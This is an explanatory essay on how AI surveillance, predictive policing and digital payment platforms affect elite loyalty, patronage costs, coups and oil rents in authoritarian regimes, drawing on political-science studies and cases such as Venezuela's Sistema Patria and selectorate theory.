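# How AI control of resources and elites affects the stability of authoritarian regimes

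## What stability means in a dictatorship, and who removes dictators

An authoritarian regime, or dictatorship, is a government that citizens have no real chance to vote out. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) defines it by the absence of fair and reasonably competitive elections. By that definition, dictatorships ruled about 40 percent of the world's countries when the book was written. Many dictatorships hold elections, so the book counts an election as ending a dictatorship only if the incumbent side loses and the winner takes office. It dates Ghana's return to democracy to 2000, when the opposition first won, while many other scholars date it to the first multiparty vote in 1992.

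A regime here means the set of basic rules, written or unwritten, about who can become leader and who has a say in policy. The same regime can continue under many leaders, as it has in China under the Communist Party.

A dictator needs other people to command the troops and collect the taxes. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) uses the term "ruling coalition" for the supporters who, together with the dictator, hold enough power to keep the regime going. Bashar al-Asad, who trained as an eye doctor, needed such a coalition when he became president of Syria in July 2000. His father, Hafez, had built one for him from old comrades-in-arms, business figures and officials of the ruling Baath Party. Hafez had also spent his last years eliminating men who might have challenged the succession. The elite consists of the ruling coalition and anyone else close enough to power to help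 remove the ruler.

Such arrangements are fragile, according to Svolik, because no court or other independent authority can hold a dictator and his allies to their promises, and because either side can turn to violence when bargaining fails. He distinguishes the dictator's trouble with the population, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, from trouble with his own allies, which he calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Most of the AI tools that dictatorships now use address control, but most dictators who lose office by force lose it because power-sharing fails. This is a large part of why the effect of AI on these regimes is hard to predict.

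### Parties, armies, families and single men

Geddes, Wright and Frantz's data set *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) sorts 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010 by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces.

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party is an example of party rule. The party stayed in power when General Manuel Ávila Camacho handed the presidency to Miguel Alemán, a civilian lawyer he had picked. Under military rule, the officer corps governs as an institution. Turkey's generals planned their 1980 coup together and voted on it, then ruled through a council of service chiefs and organised their own withdrawal from government. In a monarchy, a family holds power, as the Al Said have in Oman since the eighteenth century. Senior members of a ruling family can dismiss the monarch in extreme circumstances.

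Personalist rule is dictatorship in which one person, rather than a party or military body, controls policy, appointments and the security forces. Idi Amin's Uganda shows why the category is needed. Amin was a general who took power by force, and his government is classified as military in a rival data set because he wore a uniform. Geddes and colleagues classify it as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions. A related term is neopatrimonial rule, in which formal offices exist but power runs through personal ties and favours. The two overlap heavily, though a party or a royal family can also govern through such ties.

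Dictatorships fit these types to varying degrees. Zambia was a party dictatorship from the late 1960s, but for years Kenneth Kaunda chose the members of the party's executive committee himself, and people who owe their seats to the ruler are poorly placed to restrain him. *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (Wright 2021) treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as three dimensions along which any regime can move over time. This view is more useful for studying AI, because a tool that lets a ruler depend less on his party or army may push a regime toward personalism without any visible change of government. The personalist share of dictatorships was rising long before AI. It grew steadily after 1946, and by 2010 personalist rule rivalled party rule as the most common form.

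### Four meanings of stability

Calling a dictatorship stable can mean that the same ruler stays in office, that the regime survives whoever leads it, that the risk of a coup is low, or that few people are likely to be killed when power changes hands. A coup is an illegal attempt by insiders, usually with part of the armed forces, to remove the ruler.

A ruler's survival and a regime's survival often don't go together. In 1970 Qabus of Oman overthrew his father, Said bin Taimur, who had been sultan since 1932. The rest of the family wanted Said out because he was obstructing investment and development, and the British helped. His removal did more to repair the regime than to damage it, and the family still rules. In Libya, Muammar Qaddafi held power for four decades and his inner circle never removed him, but an uprising in 2011 led to a war that destroyed both him and his regime.

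On average, as in these cases, leaders fall more often than regimes do. Geddes and colleagues compared the two rates, leaving out leaders who died naturally or fell to a foreign invasion. In military dictatorships, a leader had a 16 to 20 percent chance of losing office in any given year, against about 13 percent for the regime. In monarchies, the figures were about 5 and 2 percent. The two rates were close only in personalist dictatorships, because the regime seldom outlasts its leader. Across all types, dictators lasted about seven years on average, half as long as regimes did. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median military or personalist regime lasted only eight. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of *How Dictatorships Work*, reports that autocracies with a dominant party last twice as long as those without one.

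The fall of a dictator is poor evidence that a dictatorship is ending. In the data, fewer than half of leadership changes brought down the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

Military regimes are short-lived and hard on their leaders, yet they are the most likely to end without coercion, through an election or a rule change that insiders accept. Coercion, in the form of invasion, coup, uprising or insurgency, ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 percent of the party regimes. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of fallen personalist rulers were exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 percent of party leaders, which gives personalist rulers good reason not to negotiate. Fewer than one in five coerced collapses produced a democracy, compared with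 nearly three-quarters of the others. Geddes and colleagues note that these are raw comparisons. Whatever made a society prone to violence may also have made it less likely to become a democracy.

### Who does the removing

People often picture a dictator falling to a crowd in the capital, as Nicolae Ceauşescu did in Romania in 1989, when a rally he had called turned against him and he was dead within days. To test how typical this is, Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. He found 316 such leaders and could establish how 303 of them lost power.

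| How the ruler lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders still account for most removals when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded. Svolik leaves out rulers who died naturally, lost a vote or passed power to an heir, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds of all dictators fall to insiders. Stalin, who died of a stroke, is not among the 316. Svolik also counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is included.

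The table is also hard to read as a ranking of threats because it leaves out the effect of uprisings that never happen. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of formal models of dictatorship, stresses that protest can shape a ruler's choices without ever taking place. A dictator who fears a revolution and prevents it by spending heavily on police does not appear in the uprising row. Crowds and insiders can also both contribute to a ruler's fall. Ceauşescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowd, but he fell when the army refused to keep using force as the protests spread. In Madagascar in October 2025, the military ousted the president after weeks of youth protests, and a coder could reasonably attribute his removal to either insiders or an uprising. The table supports the claim that insiders usually take the last step in bringing down a dictator,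 but it does not show that the population is harmless.

Coup datasets provide more recent figures, but they define coups differently. Geddes and colleagues count only removals by the military. Powell and Thyne, whose list is among the most used, also include attempts by other elites within the state. They require the attempt to be overt and call it a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The broadest registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. A little over half of the attempts succeeded. The conspiracy count is the least reliable, because plots that stay secret leave no record and a ruler who wants a purge can invent a plot.

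Coups became rarer and then came back. Africa had about four a year between 1960 and 2000 and about two a year from then until 2019, according to TRT World's *1950 to 2023*, which draws on Powell and Thyne's research. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven from 2020 to 2025. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful ones over roughly the same years, and an attempt in Benin in December 2025.

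Several of the victims were elected presidents rather than dictators, but men who take power by coup can be overthrown in the same way. Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba seized Burkina Faso in January 2022, and fellow officers dismissed him that September. In Niger, the head of the presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, overthrew the president he was supposed to protect in 2023. On 29 August 2026, soldiers mutinied against Tchiani and fought his loyalists across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry claimed to have regained control, as allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) recounts.

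### The AI tools

Four groups of AI tools bear on all this, and they are at very different stages.

Predictive systems merge previously separate databases, such as police files, phone locations and bank transactions, and flag people whose records match a pattern that officials have marked as suspicious or that the software has learned from past cases. The best-known example is China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in the Xinjiang region. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare it with five other systems, including systems in the United States and Britain. They name centralising administrative data for policing and political punishment as one of the features that enable authoritarian practices under both elected and unelected governments.

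Face and voice recognition software converts an image or recording into numbers and compares them with stored examples, which can identify a person filmed by a street camera. Related software identifies people by their walk, or transcribes phone calls so that an agency can search them. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, a 2026 survey of six autocracies, describes such systems in daily use. Belarus has connected more than 13,000 cameras to its security service's biometric databases and has searched old footage for people who marched in 2020 and 2021. After the arrest of Istanbul's mayor set off protests, Turkey matched street video against social media profiles and detained about 2,000 people.

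Generated text and automated agents both use large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. A model can write propaganda, summarise reports or detect sarcasm that older keyword filters missed. An agent is a model with access to other software, which lets it carry out a task in many steps, such as going through one person's messages, bank records and location history. Chinese platforms have replaced much of their human censorship with language models, keeping people for training and the most politically sensitive cases. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the falling cost of running advanced models is making this kind of analysis affordable for poorer states, whereas only a few repressive governments were using AI in 2021.

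Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each shot. Their use to control a ruler's own population or army is still only a prospect. The Insider covers topics from prison cameras to cryptocurrency theft but mentions no armed machine guarding a palace or a square. This omission is weak evidence, since a ruler might well hide such a force. Still, nothing suggests that any dictator at the end of 2026 can do without soldiers willing to shoot.

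Some of the tools in use fall short of their reputation. By May 2026 Russia had connected only about 7 percent of its 15 million cameras to AI. Its security service, the FSB, commissioned a system called Spider to read the news, identify activists and forecast protests. The contractor could not make it work, the project stopped, and duty officers kept drafting daily summaries with their older tools. Some of the evidence that these tools work comes from people with a reason to boast, such as the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, who announced in July 2026 that biometric software was helping to identify hundreds of suspects.

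The long life of present-day dictatorships also doesn't prove much about AI. *Perfect Dictatorship*, on regimes that hold elections they do not intend to lose, cites 2014 research by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz which found that dictatorships had more than doubled their rates of survival as this type spread. Most of that gain came before face recognition was reliable, and all of it came before modern language models. Evidence that AI keeps a regime in power has to show an effect beyond that trend.

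A tool's effect on stability therefore depends on which threats it lowers, which it raises, and for whom. A ruler and his coalition do not always benefit from the same tools. Cameras that prevent demonstrations protect both the dictator and his generals, but software that lets the dictator do without a particular general protects only the dictator. If the general sees this coming, he has a reason to move against the dictator while still in command of troops.

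## Patronage and the price of loyalty

A dictator's allies mostly stay loyal because they benefit from it. They may receive a ministry, an import licence, a road contract or an assurance that the police will ignore their crimes. Political scientists call such benefits patronage when the giver expects political support in return.

*Neopatrimonial Regimes and Political Transitions in Africa* (Bratton and Van de Walle, 1994) explains how patronage works in neopatrimonial regimes, which depend on it most heavily. The chief executive holds authority through personal favours rather than law or ideology. Officials take posts mainly to gain wealth and status, and they deliberately blur the line between public and private money. Favours exist in every government, but Bratton and Van de Walle call a regime neopatrimonial only where favours are the core of politics. They judged this to be the case across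 Africa and in a few other states, such as Haiti, the Philippines and Indonesia. But African regimes vary a good deal in how closely they fit the term.

Favours usually pass through several people. A president gives a minister control of the public works budget. The minister gives contracts to provincial businessmen and party bosses, who hand out labouring jobs, food or licences in their own districts. These middlemen are brokers, and the people at the end of the chain are clients. In return, clients turn out for rallies and elections and show deference by referring decisions upward. In *Vías de salida de los regímenes sultánicos*, Snyder pictures the arrangement as a wheel, with the ruler at the hub and patronage running along the spokes.

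A good broker knows which families are poor, who complains about the government and who will turn out when asked. His clients also owe their jobs to him more than to the president. A ruler who wants to get rid of him has to find somebody with the same knowledge and ties, so the broker can demand more for his loyalty.

### When the money runs out

Bratton and Van de Walle argue that neopatrimonial regimes tend to run short of money because patronage drains the budget and hinders growth. Unpaid civil servants join the protesters, as they did in Benin in 1989 under Mathieu Kérékou. The decisive confrontation comes when the government cannot pay its soldiers.

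Bratton and Van de Walle studied 21 political transitions in sub-Saharan Africa between November 1989 and May 1991. Opposition protesters started 16 of them and incumbent leaders started five. This is compatible with Svolik's finding that insiders remove most of the dictators who fall, since he counted who removed the dictator and they counted who started the transition.

Elites in these regimes split over access to spoils much more than over whether to liberalise. Rulers rotate ministers so that none can build a following, and they expel potential rivals. Those who remain inside have no independent power base and a record of corruption, so most of them depend on the ruler's survival in power. Those outside have strong reason to oppose him, and Bratton and Van de Walle noted how often former insiders led the opposition.

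*Dictators with Empty Pockets*, a later statistical study of all sub-Saharan countries, supports the link between patronage and political change. Variables associated with patronage helped explain when rulers made concessions in the 1980s and 1990s and how far those concessions went, while economic conditions and foreign aid were generally weak predictors. Rulers seem to have responded more to pressure from their own networks than to hardship in the country at large.

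Some coalitions are also held together by more than money. The political scientists Levitsky and Way compared the ruling parties of Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique and Zimbabwe, all of which had held power for at least a decade by 1990 and then faced serious economic crises and strong opposition. The Kenyan and Zambian parties, which had organised almost exclusively around patronage, eventually lost elections and left power, Zambia's in 1991 and Kenya's in 2002. The parties in Mozambique and Zimbabwe, which had come to power through violent liberation struggles, kept it. With only four cases, other explanations are possible, but people who have fought a war together plausibly have reasons to stay loyal when patronage runs out.

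### Who receives a share

A ruler with money still has to decide how widely to spread it. Leonardo Arriola's *Patronage and Political Stability in Africa* (2009) studied this by counting ministers. A ministry gives its holder a budget and jobs to distribute, and governments publish the names of ministers but not those of people they bribe. Cabinet size is therefore a rough public measure of how many powerful people a ruler has won over with patronage. Comparing African countries over time, Arriola found that leaders who enlarged their cabinets faced a lower risk of a coup and stayed in office longer.

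Cabinet size is an imperfect measure because posts differ in value, and because a ruler who already feels safe may find it easier to appoint more people. A large cabinet that benefits the ruler may still harm the public. *Cabinet size and governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which uses newer data on the number of ministers, reports worse governance where cabinets are larger, both between countries and within the same country over time. According to *Dominant party rule, elections, and cabinet instability in African autocracies*, dominant-party, personalist and military leaders all use cabinet posts to hold their coalitions together, but some can reshuffle ministers more safely than others.

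Snyder's evidence comes from case histories, and the clearest comparisons are between fathers and sons in two family dynasties. In Nicaragua, Anastasio Somoza García's patronage network included much of the country's elite, and his regime lasted a long time. His son, Anastasio Somoza Debayle, excluded many of those people, and a revolution overthrew him in 1979. In Haiti, François Duvalier had a broad network and his rule was stable. The network weakened under his son Jean-Claude, and the dynasty fell in 1986.

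Snyder argues that how such a regime ends depends on whether the army can act on its own, as well as on exclusion. In Iran, Nicaragua and Cuba, the rulers had divided and bought their officer corps so thoroughly that the officers could not turn against them. Businessmen and politicians who wanted the ruler gone had no allies in the army, so they joined the revolutionaries. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos left some career officers in place who resented his loyalists, and their failed coup in 1986 set off his fall and a transfer to civilian rule.

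Snyder's earlier work was less informative about rulers who survive a crisis. Brownlee (2002), in *…And yet they persist*, added Syria, Iraq, Libya and Tunisia to Snyder's cases, bringing the total to fifteen. He concluded that if no foreign patron restrains a ruler from using force, extensive patronage ties can help him defeat his domestic enemies, even though the same ties isolate him and provoke unrest.

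All four regimes that Brownlee added have since fallen. A foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's in 2003, uprisings ended Tunisia's and, with NATO bombing, Libya's in 2011, and rebels ended Syria's when they took Damascus in December 2024. Brownlee's argument explains how such rulers get through a particular crisis, but it does not predict that they will last.

### What a supporter costs

Selectorate theory offers a way to calculate how much a ruler has to pay for support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory uses W, the number of people whose support the ruler needs, and S, the number of people from whom he could draw those supporters.

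The Soviet Union shows why it matters how large S is, meaning the pool of people eligible for senior posts. Under the tsars, these posts went to aristocrats, so the pool was small. The Communists opened it to almost everyone, and Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family, could rise to the top. Stalin's subordinates knew he could replace them from an enormous pool, which gave them a strong reason to submit.

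In a simplified version of the model, the state has revenue R each year. The ruler pays each of his W supporters an amount z and keeps the rest. A challenger takes power if he can persuade one of those supporters to defect. He does this by offering one year's entire revenue, which comes to R/W for each member of his new coalition. He cannot credibly promise payments in later years, because once in power he will choose the coalition he prefers. A defector therefore has only a W/S chance of a place in any later year, while a loyal supporter is certain of one.

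Suppose that supporters value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. An income of z every year is then worth z + 0.9z + 0.81z and so on, which adds up to 10z. Defecting is worth R/W now, plus the W/S chance of an income whose later years are worth 9z. The ruler is safe if

10z ≥ R/W + 9z × W/S

Multiplying both sides by W and rearranging gives the total that he has to spend:

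Wz ≥ R / (10 − 9W/S)

The table shows the result when R is 100.

| Supporters needed (W) | Pool (S) | W/S | Ruler must spend | Each supporter receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 90 | 180 | 0.5 | 18 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 100 | 0.9 | 53 | 0.58 |
| 900 | 90,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |

The ruler needs 90 supporters in each of the first three rows, but his total cost rises fivefold as the pool of potential supporters shrinks. In the last row he needs ten times as many supporters and pays the same total as in the first. The price of loyalty depends on how easily he can replace his supporters, not on their number alone.

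A ruler also has to pay more when supporters are less patient. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the bill in the first row rises from 10 to about 50. Supporters who think the regime may not last have less reason to wait for future payments, so a ruler in trouble has to pay more when he can least afford it.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. Supporters care only about private payments, and twice the money is worth twice as much to them. The challenger has the same revenue as the ruler and later pays the same yearly amount. He chooses supporters at random from the pool. A single defection brings down the ruler, and a defector risks his place but not his life. The full theory also includes public goods, such as roads and schools, which become a cheaper way to please supporters as their number grows.

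Jessica Weeks objects in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that members of a small coalition often keep their power when the ruler loses his. A general with a loyal division or a party chief with decades of seniority may expect a place under any ruler. In the model, his chance of joining the next coalition would be much higher than W/S, so the current ruler would have to pay more for his loyalty.

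The model also doesn't reproduce the collapse Bratton and Van de Walle describe. If revenue halves, the challenger has half as much to offer, so the ruler needs only half as much to keep supporters loyal. Collapse requires something the equations leave out, such as a level of pay below which soldiers desert no matter who is president, or protests that unpaid clerks can join.

### Making brokers replaceable

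AI could change the price of loyalty by changing S. Suppose that a ruler depends on 90 provincial brokers and that only 180 people in the country have the local knowledge to do the job (the second row of the table). Now suppose that the state pays clients directly and uses software to check whether they attend rallies, what they post and whom they call. The brokers' knowledge is then stored in a database, so almost any competent official can replace them. If S grows from 180 to 9,000 as a result, the ruler's bill falls from 18 to 10.

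Work that only a few specialists can do has the opposite effect. If 90 of the 100 people able to run the new system have to stay loyal, the third row of the table applies and the price is 53. A ruler who replaces his provincial bosses with AI and comes to depend on a small group of engineers may pay more for loyalty and be less secure.

The saving also depends on what the remaining supporters expect. The original theory assumes that a loyal supporter is certain to keep his place, but members of Stalin's inner circle had no such certainty. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) analyzes the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a challenger. Loyalty then brings no advantage in later years, so supporters compare only this year's offers. The challenger offers everything, so the ruler has to spend all his revenue to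 match him.

Real coalitions fall between these extremes. To extend the simplified model to them, let q be a supporter's chance of holding a place in any later year if he stays with the ruler. The ruler's bill becomes R / (1 + 9(q − W/S)). With R at 100 and W/S at 0.01, he pays 10 when q is 1, about 18 when q is 0.5 and about 55 when q is 0.1. A wider gap between a supporter's prospects with him and with somebody else lowers the bill.

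A tool that makes people replaceable lowers W/S, which is good for the ruler, but it may also lower supporters' estimate of q, because they see how easily he can now do without them. In the broker example, the ruler's bill falls from 18 to 10 only if the brokers stay sure of keeping their places. If they put their chance of keeping them below about 51 percent, he pays more than he did before he bought the system. A ruler could try to avoid this by promising to keep his supporters, but no court will enforce the promise.

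Zeilberger also concludes that members of the coalition may tolerate a purge of their colleagues, because a purge makes everyone less certain of staying and so forces the ruler to pay the survivors more. Insiders may even have a reason to destabilise the coalition themselves. The effect weakens as the coalition grows.

The historical record only partly fits this account. The purge-prone regimes that Zeilberger lists were corrupt, which is consistent with higher private payments. But the model also implies more spending on public goods, and Zeilberger concedes that the regimes of Stalin and Idi Amin seem to contradict this. One possible reason is that both men had weakened every potential challenger, so their supporters still saw no better prospect elsewhere.

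### Paying clients directly

The operator of a state payment system decides who gets paid and how much. In some designs, the operator also decides what the money can buy and when it expires. Shenzhen tried this on a small scale in October 2020, when it gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each in China's central-bank digital currency. They could spend it only in participating shops in one district, and it expired after about a week.

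AI can help a government choose who receives benefits. In 2020 Togo, where a father and then his son have held power since 1967, sent pandemic relief straight to people's mobile phones. The government first used the voter register to decide who qualified. It then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and academic researchers on a machine-learning system that estimated from phone records which subscribers were poorest. A village chief or party secretary might otherwise have made that judgement. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the method missed fewer poor people than selecting whole districts would have, but more than a full register of households would have. A government could in principle train the same kind of model to estimate loyalty instead of poverty.

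Venezuela has tested such a system as patronage for the longest time. Nicolás Maduro's government introduced the *carnet de la patria*, or fatherland card, in early 2017, with technical help from the Chinese company ZTE. The card links holders to an online platform, Sistema Patria, and to an electronic wallet. Reuters reported in 2018 that the database held family details, employment, income, property, medical history, benefits received, social media accounts, party membership and whether the person had voted. By then, according to the government, about 18 million people had a card, more than half of the population.

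The database also covers people who never signed up. *Monitoring mechanisms*, from the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), quotes an expert who says some Venezuelans appear in it because a registered relative or acquaintance listed them. 2001online's *Bonos y montos activos en el Sistema Patria este 16 de abril* (2026) reported that in April 2026 users were still being told to keep their job and family data up to date and answer monthly surveys to avoid trouble with payments.

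The platform pays household allowances that rise with family size, along with money for schoolchildren, disabled people, and pregnant and nursing women. Pensioners were expecting a bonus worth about 58 dollars in March 2026, according to 2001online's *Billetera Sistema Patria* (2026). Users can spend the money on petrol, phone credit and household bills or transfer it to a bank account. Because they can move it out of the platform's wallet, the government's main hold over them is next month's payment.

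Defenders of the Sistema Patria platform are proud that it bypasses middlemen. *Estos son los bonos que el Sistema Patria entregará en febrero* (2026), published on the pro-government site Aporrea, describes it as the only official channel for these benefits and stresses that the money arrives directly.

The ruling party still relied on human brokers. Neighbourhood committees with ties to the party distributed subsidised food, and party members had lists of people to bring to the polls. At the May 2018 presidential election, the party put up red tents near polling stations, where activists scanned the cards of people who had voted. Maduro had said beforehand that he was considering a prize for card holders who turned out. A scan can show that someone turned out but not how they voted, though a voter who depends on the card may not be sure of that.

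The election of July 2024 is the best evidence on whether the payments bought support. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner but published no detailed results. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from more than 80 percent of the voting machines gave its candidate about two-thirds of the vote and Maduro about 3.3 million votes. Even allowing for the millions of Venezuelans who had emigrated, and for some exaggeration in the official number of cards, a great many card holders must have voted against him or stayed home.

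Maduro kept power anyway because the military command and the security services stayed with him. In selectorate theory's terms, card holders were never part of W. The card gave the government leverage over people whose support it could survive without, but it did much less to reduce Maduro's dependence on his military commanders.

Those commanders' subordinates now receive money through the same platform. In July 2026 it paid public employees, including staff of the defence ministry and the security agencies, a bonus of about 120 dollars, with the amount usually depending on the recipient's post. Security personnel received about 75 dollars more, according to Caraota Digital's *Los dos bonos que comenzaron a pagar este 29 de julio* (2026). The government had set the minimum total monthly income at 240 dollars in April, so bonuses of this size give it real influence over junior officers and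 clerks.

US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York to face charges, and Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez replaced him. EUAA's *Aftermath of US intervention* describes the structure of his authoritarian government as intact, although Rodríguez has distanced herself from his style and works closely with Washington. Sistema Patria kept running under her. After two earthquakes in June, the government used it to register affected families and pay them relief, according to Lugo's (2026) state radio report, *Sistema Patria habilita registro especial y Bono de Contingencia 2026*.

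A foreign raid removed Maduro, so his fall is little evidence of whether insiders would have done so. The handover does show that whoever holds office can use a payment platform. The successor to a traditional patron has to win over the patron's brokers one by one, while Rodríguez inherited a working list of recipients. The platform may therefore help a regime outlast its ruler, but it could also give plotters a reason to seize power. It has not kept the elite united, and in June the Associated Press reported, in *Venezuela's ruling party unity cracks as Delcy Rodríguez shifts Chávez-era policies* (2026), that the party was dividing over her changes.

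Venezuela's Homeland Card links a database to a digital wallet, and it works without AI. AI would mainly make it easier to check on recipients, for example by reading what they write online and adjusting their payments in response. That might make open dissent riskier, but it would not reveal how people voted in a secret ballot. The government already had enough information to frighten people in 2024.

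### What brokers do that a platform cannot

A payment system can replace the broker's cash and some of his knowledge, but his authority is harder to replace. A chief or landowner can settle a dispute, calm a crowd or keep young men out of a rebellion because people accept his word, and he had that standing before the ruler paid him.

Evidence from Africa suggests that this authority protects rulers even against military coups. *Rethinking Coup Risk*, which covers 44 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2000, found that rulers who allied with established rural elites prevented coups better than those who focused on buying off city dwellers. The data end before mobile payments existed, and rulers who were already strong may have found such alliances easier. Still, a transfer to a villager's phone is a closer substitute for the urban subsidies in that study than for an alliance with his chief.

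Software can also miss what a broker would notice. Phone records may show that a man is poor and calls his cousin in the opposition, but a neighbour knows whether they talk about politics or family. Clients who understand what the system measures can attend rallies and post slogans, then do as they like when they aren't being monitored. Clients deceive brokers too, and brokers deceive the ruler, so a platform may still be an improvement for him. He has to weigh the software's errors against the brokers', and nobody has yet measured the two side by side in a dictatorship.

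The dismissed brokers are the more serious danger. Bratton and Van de Walle found such people leading opposition movements, although selectorate theory treats those who lose their place as harmless. A dismissed provincial boss still has his money, his relatives and his knowledge of how the regime works, and his former clients may now have nobody to speak for them in the capital. A ruler could keep paying him to do nothing, but that would use up much of the money saved by replacing him.

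Excluded elites can threaten a ruler even without allies in the army. According to Snyder, excluded businessmen and politicians in Iran, Nicaragua and Cuba joined the revolutionaries and helped bring down the ruler, but the revolutionaries then turned on them.

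## Control of resources and rents

A ruler can hand out only what he controls, so the source of his money matters as much as the amount. Rent is income from controlling a resource or privilege, above what competition would pay. If a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to produce and sells for 70, the 60-dollar difference is rent. A licence can also produce rent, so a dictator can make a businessman rich without spending tax money by giving him the only permit to import cement, which lets him charge far more than the cement costs him.

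In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a government that receives large rents from foreigners. He observed that oil production had little connection with the rest of the economy, so a government that lived on oil revenue could grow without taxing its citizens. It was then freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that later writers condensed the idea into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

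Rents pay for loyalty and police, but they also increase what a challenger gains by seizing the state. When Muammar Qaddafi and a group of junior officers overthrew Libya's king in 1969, they gained an oil income that had not existed ten years earlier. In the price of loyalty formula, the two effects of rents cancel out, so oil makes a ruler safer only if he can use it in ways a challenger cannot match, for example by building a loyal guard before anyone tries to overthrow him.

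### The evidence from oil

Michael Ross tested the idea worldwide in 2001, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, while other commodities did not. Ross examined three possible reasons. Oil governments may buy off discontent with low taxes and patronage. They may spend more on internal security. Or their economies may grow without the changes in education and work that usually lead people to demand a say in government.

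Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported finding no such effect. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with itself over time to control for lasting national differences associated with oil. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight fitted the expected pattern. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had looked only at countries with resources. Those countries had become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil had become much more so.

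Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant oil from 100 to 500 dollars of production per person a year, countries without it became democratic five times as often.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to ownership. Until the late 1960s, seven foreign companies dominated the industry and kept most of the rent. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove this explanation because they lack reliable data on nationalisation.

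Smith and Waldner accept that oil has effects but doubt that there is a general resource curse. They find the curse almost entirely among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they think even that result comes from the way researchers choose their cases. The region once had many small principalities. Those with oil were more likely to become independent states, while others became part of larger neighbours. A list of today's countries therefore includes the small oil monarchies but omits similar principalities without oil, so oil appears to have made the monarchies autocratic when it may only have helped them become independent. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) sets out this argument formally. Once Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find a curse.

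In Latin America, by contrast, dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil, according to Thad Dunning's research, which *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarises. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents on any of them.

These disputes are about whether oil prevents democracy, but dictatorships also fall to other dictatorships. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) examines the two outcomes separately, using data on 114 countries from 1947 to 2007 (4,138 country-years). In an average year, 2.4 percent of the regimes fell to a rival autocratic group and 2.2 percent to democracy. When a country's oil income rose above its own long-run average, its regime became less likely to fall to rival autocrats, but its chance of becoming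 a democracy hardly changed.

Countries that were richer in oil on average democratised less often, but this is weaker evidence because such countries may differ from others in many lasting ways. The finding about rival autocrats holds both before and after 1980, though it becomes less certain when the Middle East is left out. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because in one version of the model a large rise in oil income cuts the yearly risk by about four percentage points, which is more than the whole average risk.

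Wright and colleagues also found that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces as oil income rises, and they suggest that this deters coups. Soldiers with better pay and equipment have less reason to rebel, but a larger army also has more power to do so. Nordvik's *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (2019) found evidence of both effects by separating onshore from offshore oil. World oil prices mostly change for reasons outside any one producer's politics, so a price jump works somewhat like an experiment. Higher prices led to more coups in countries whose oil was mostly onshore and to fewer where it was mostly offshore. The 2014 working-paper version covers 172 countries from 1900 to 2012.

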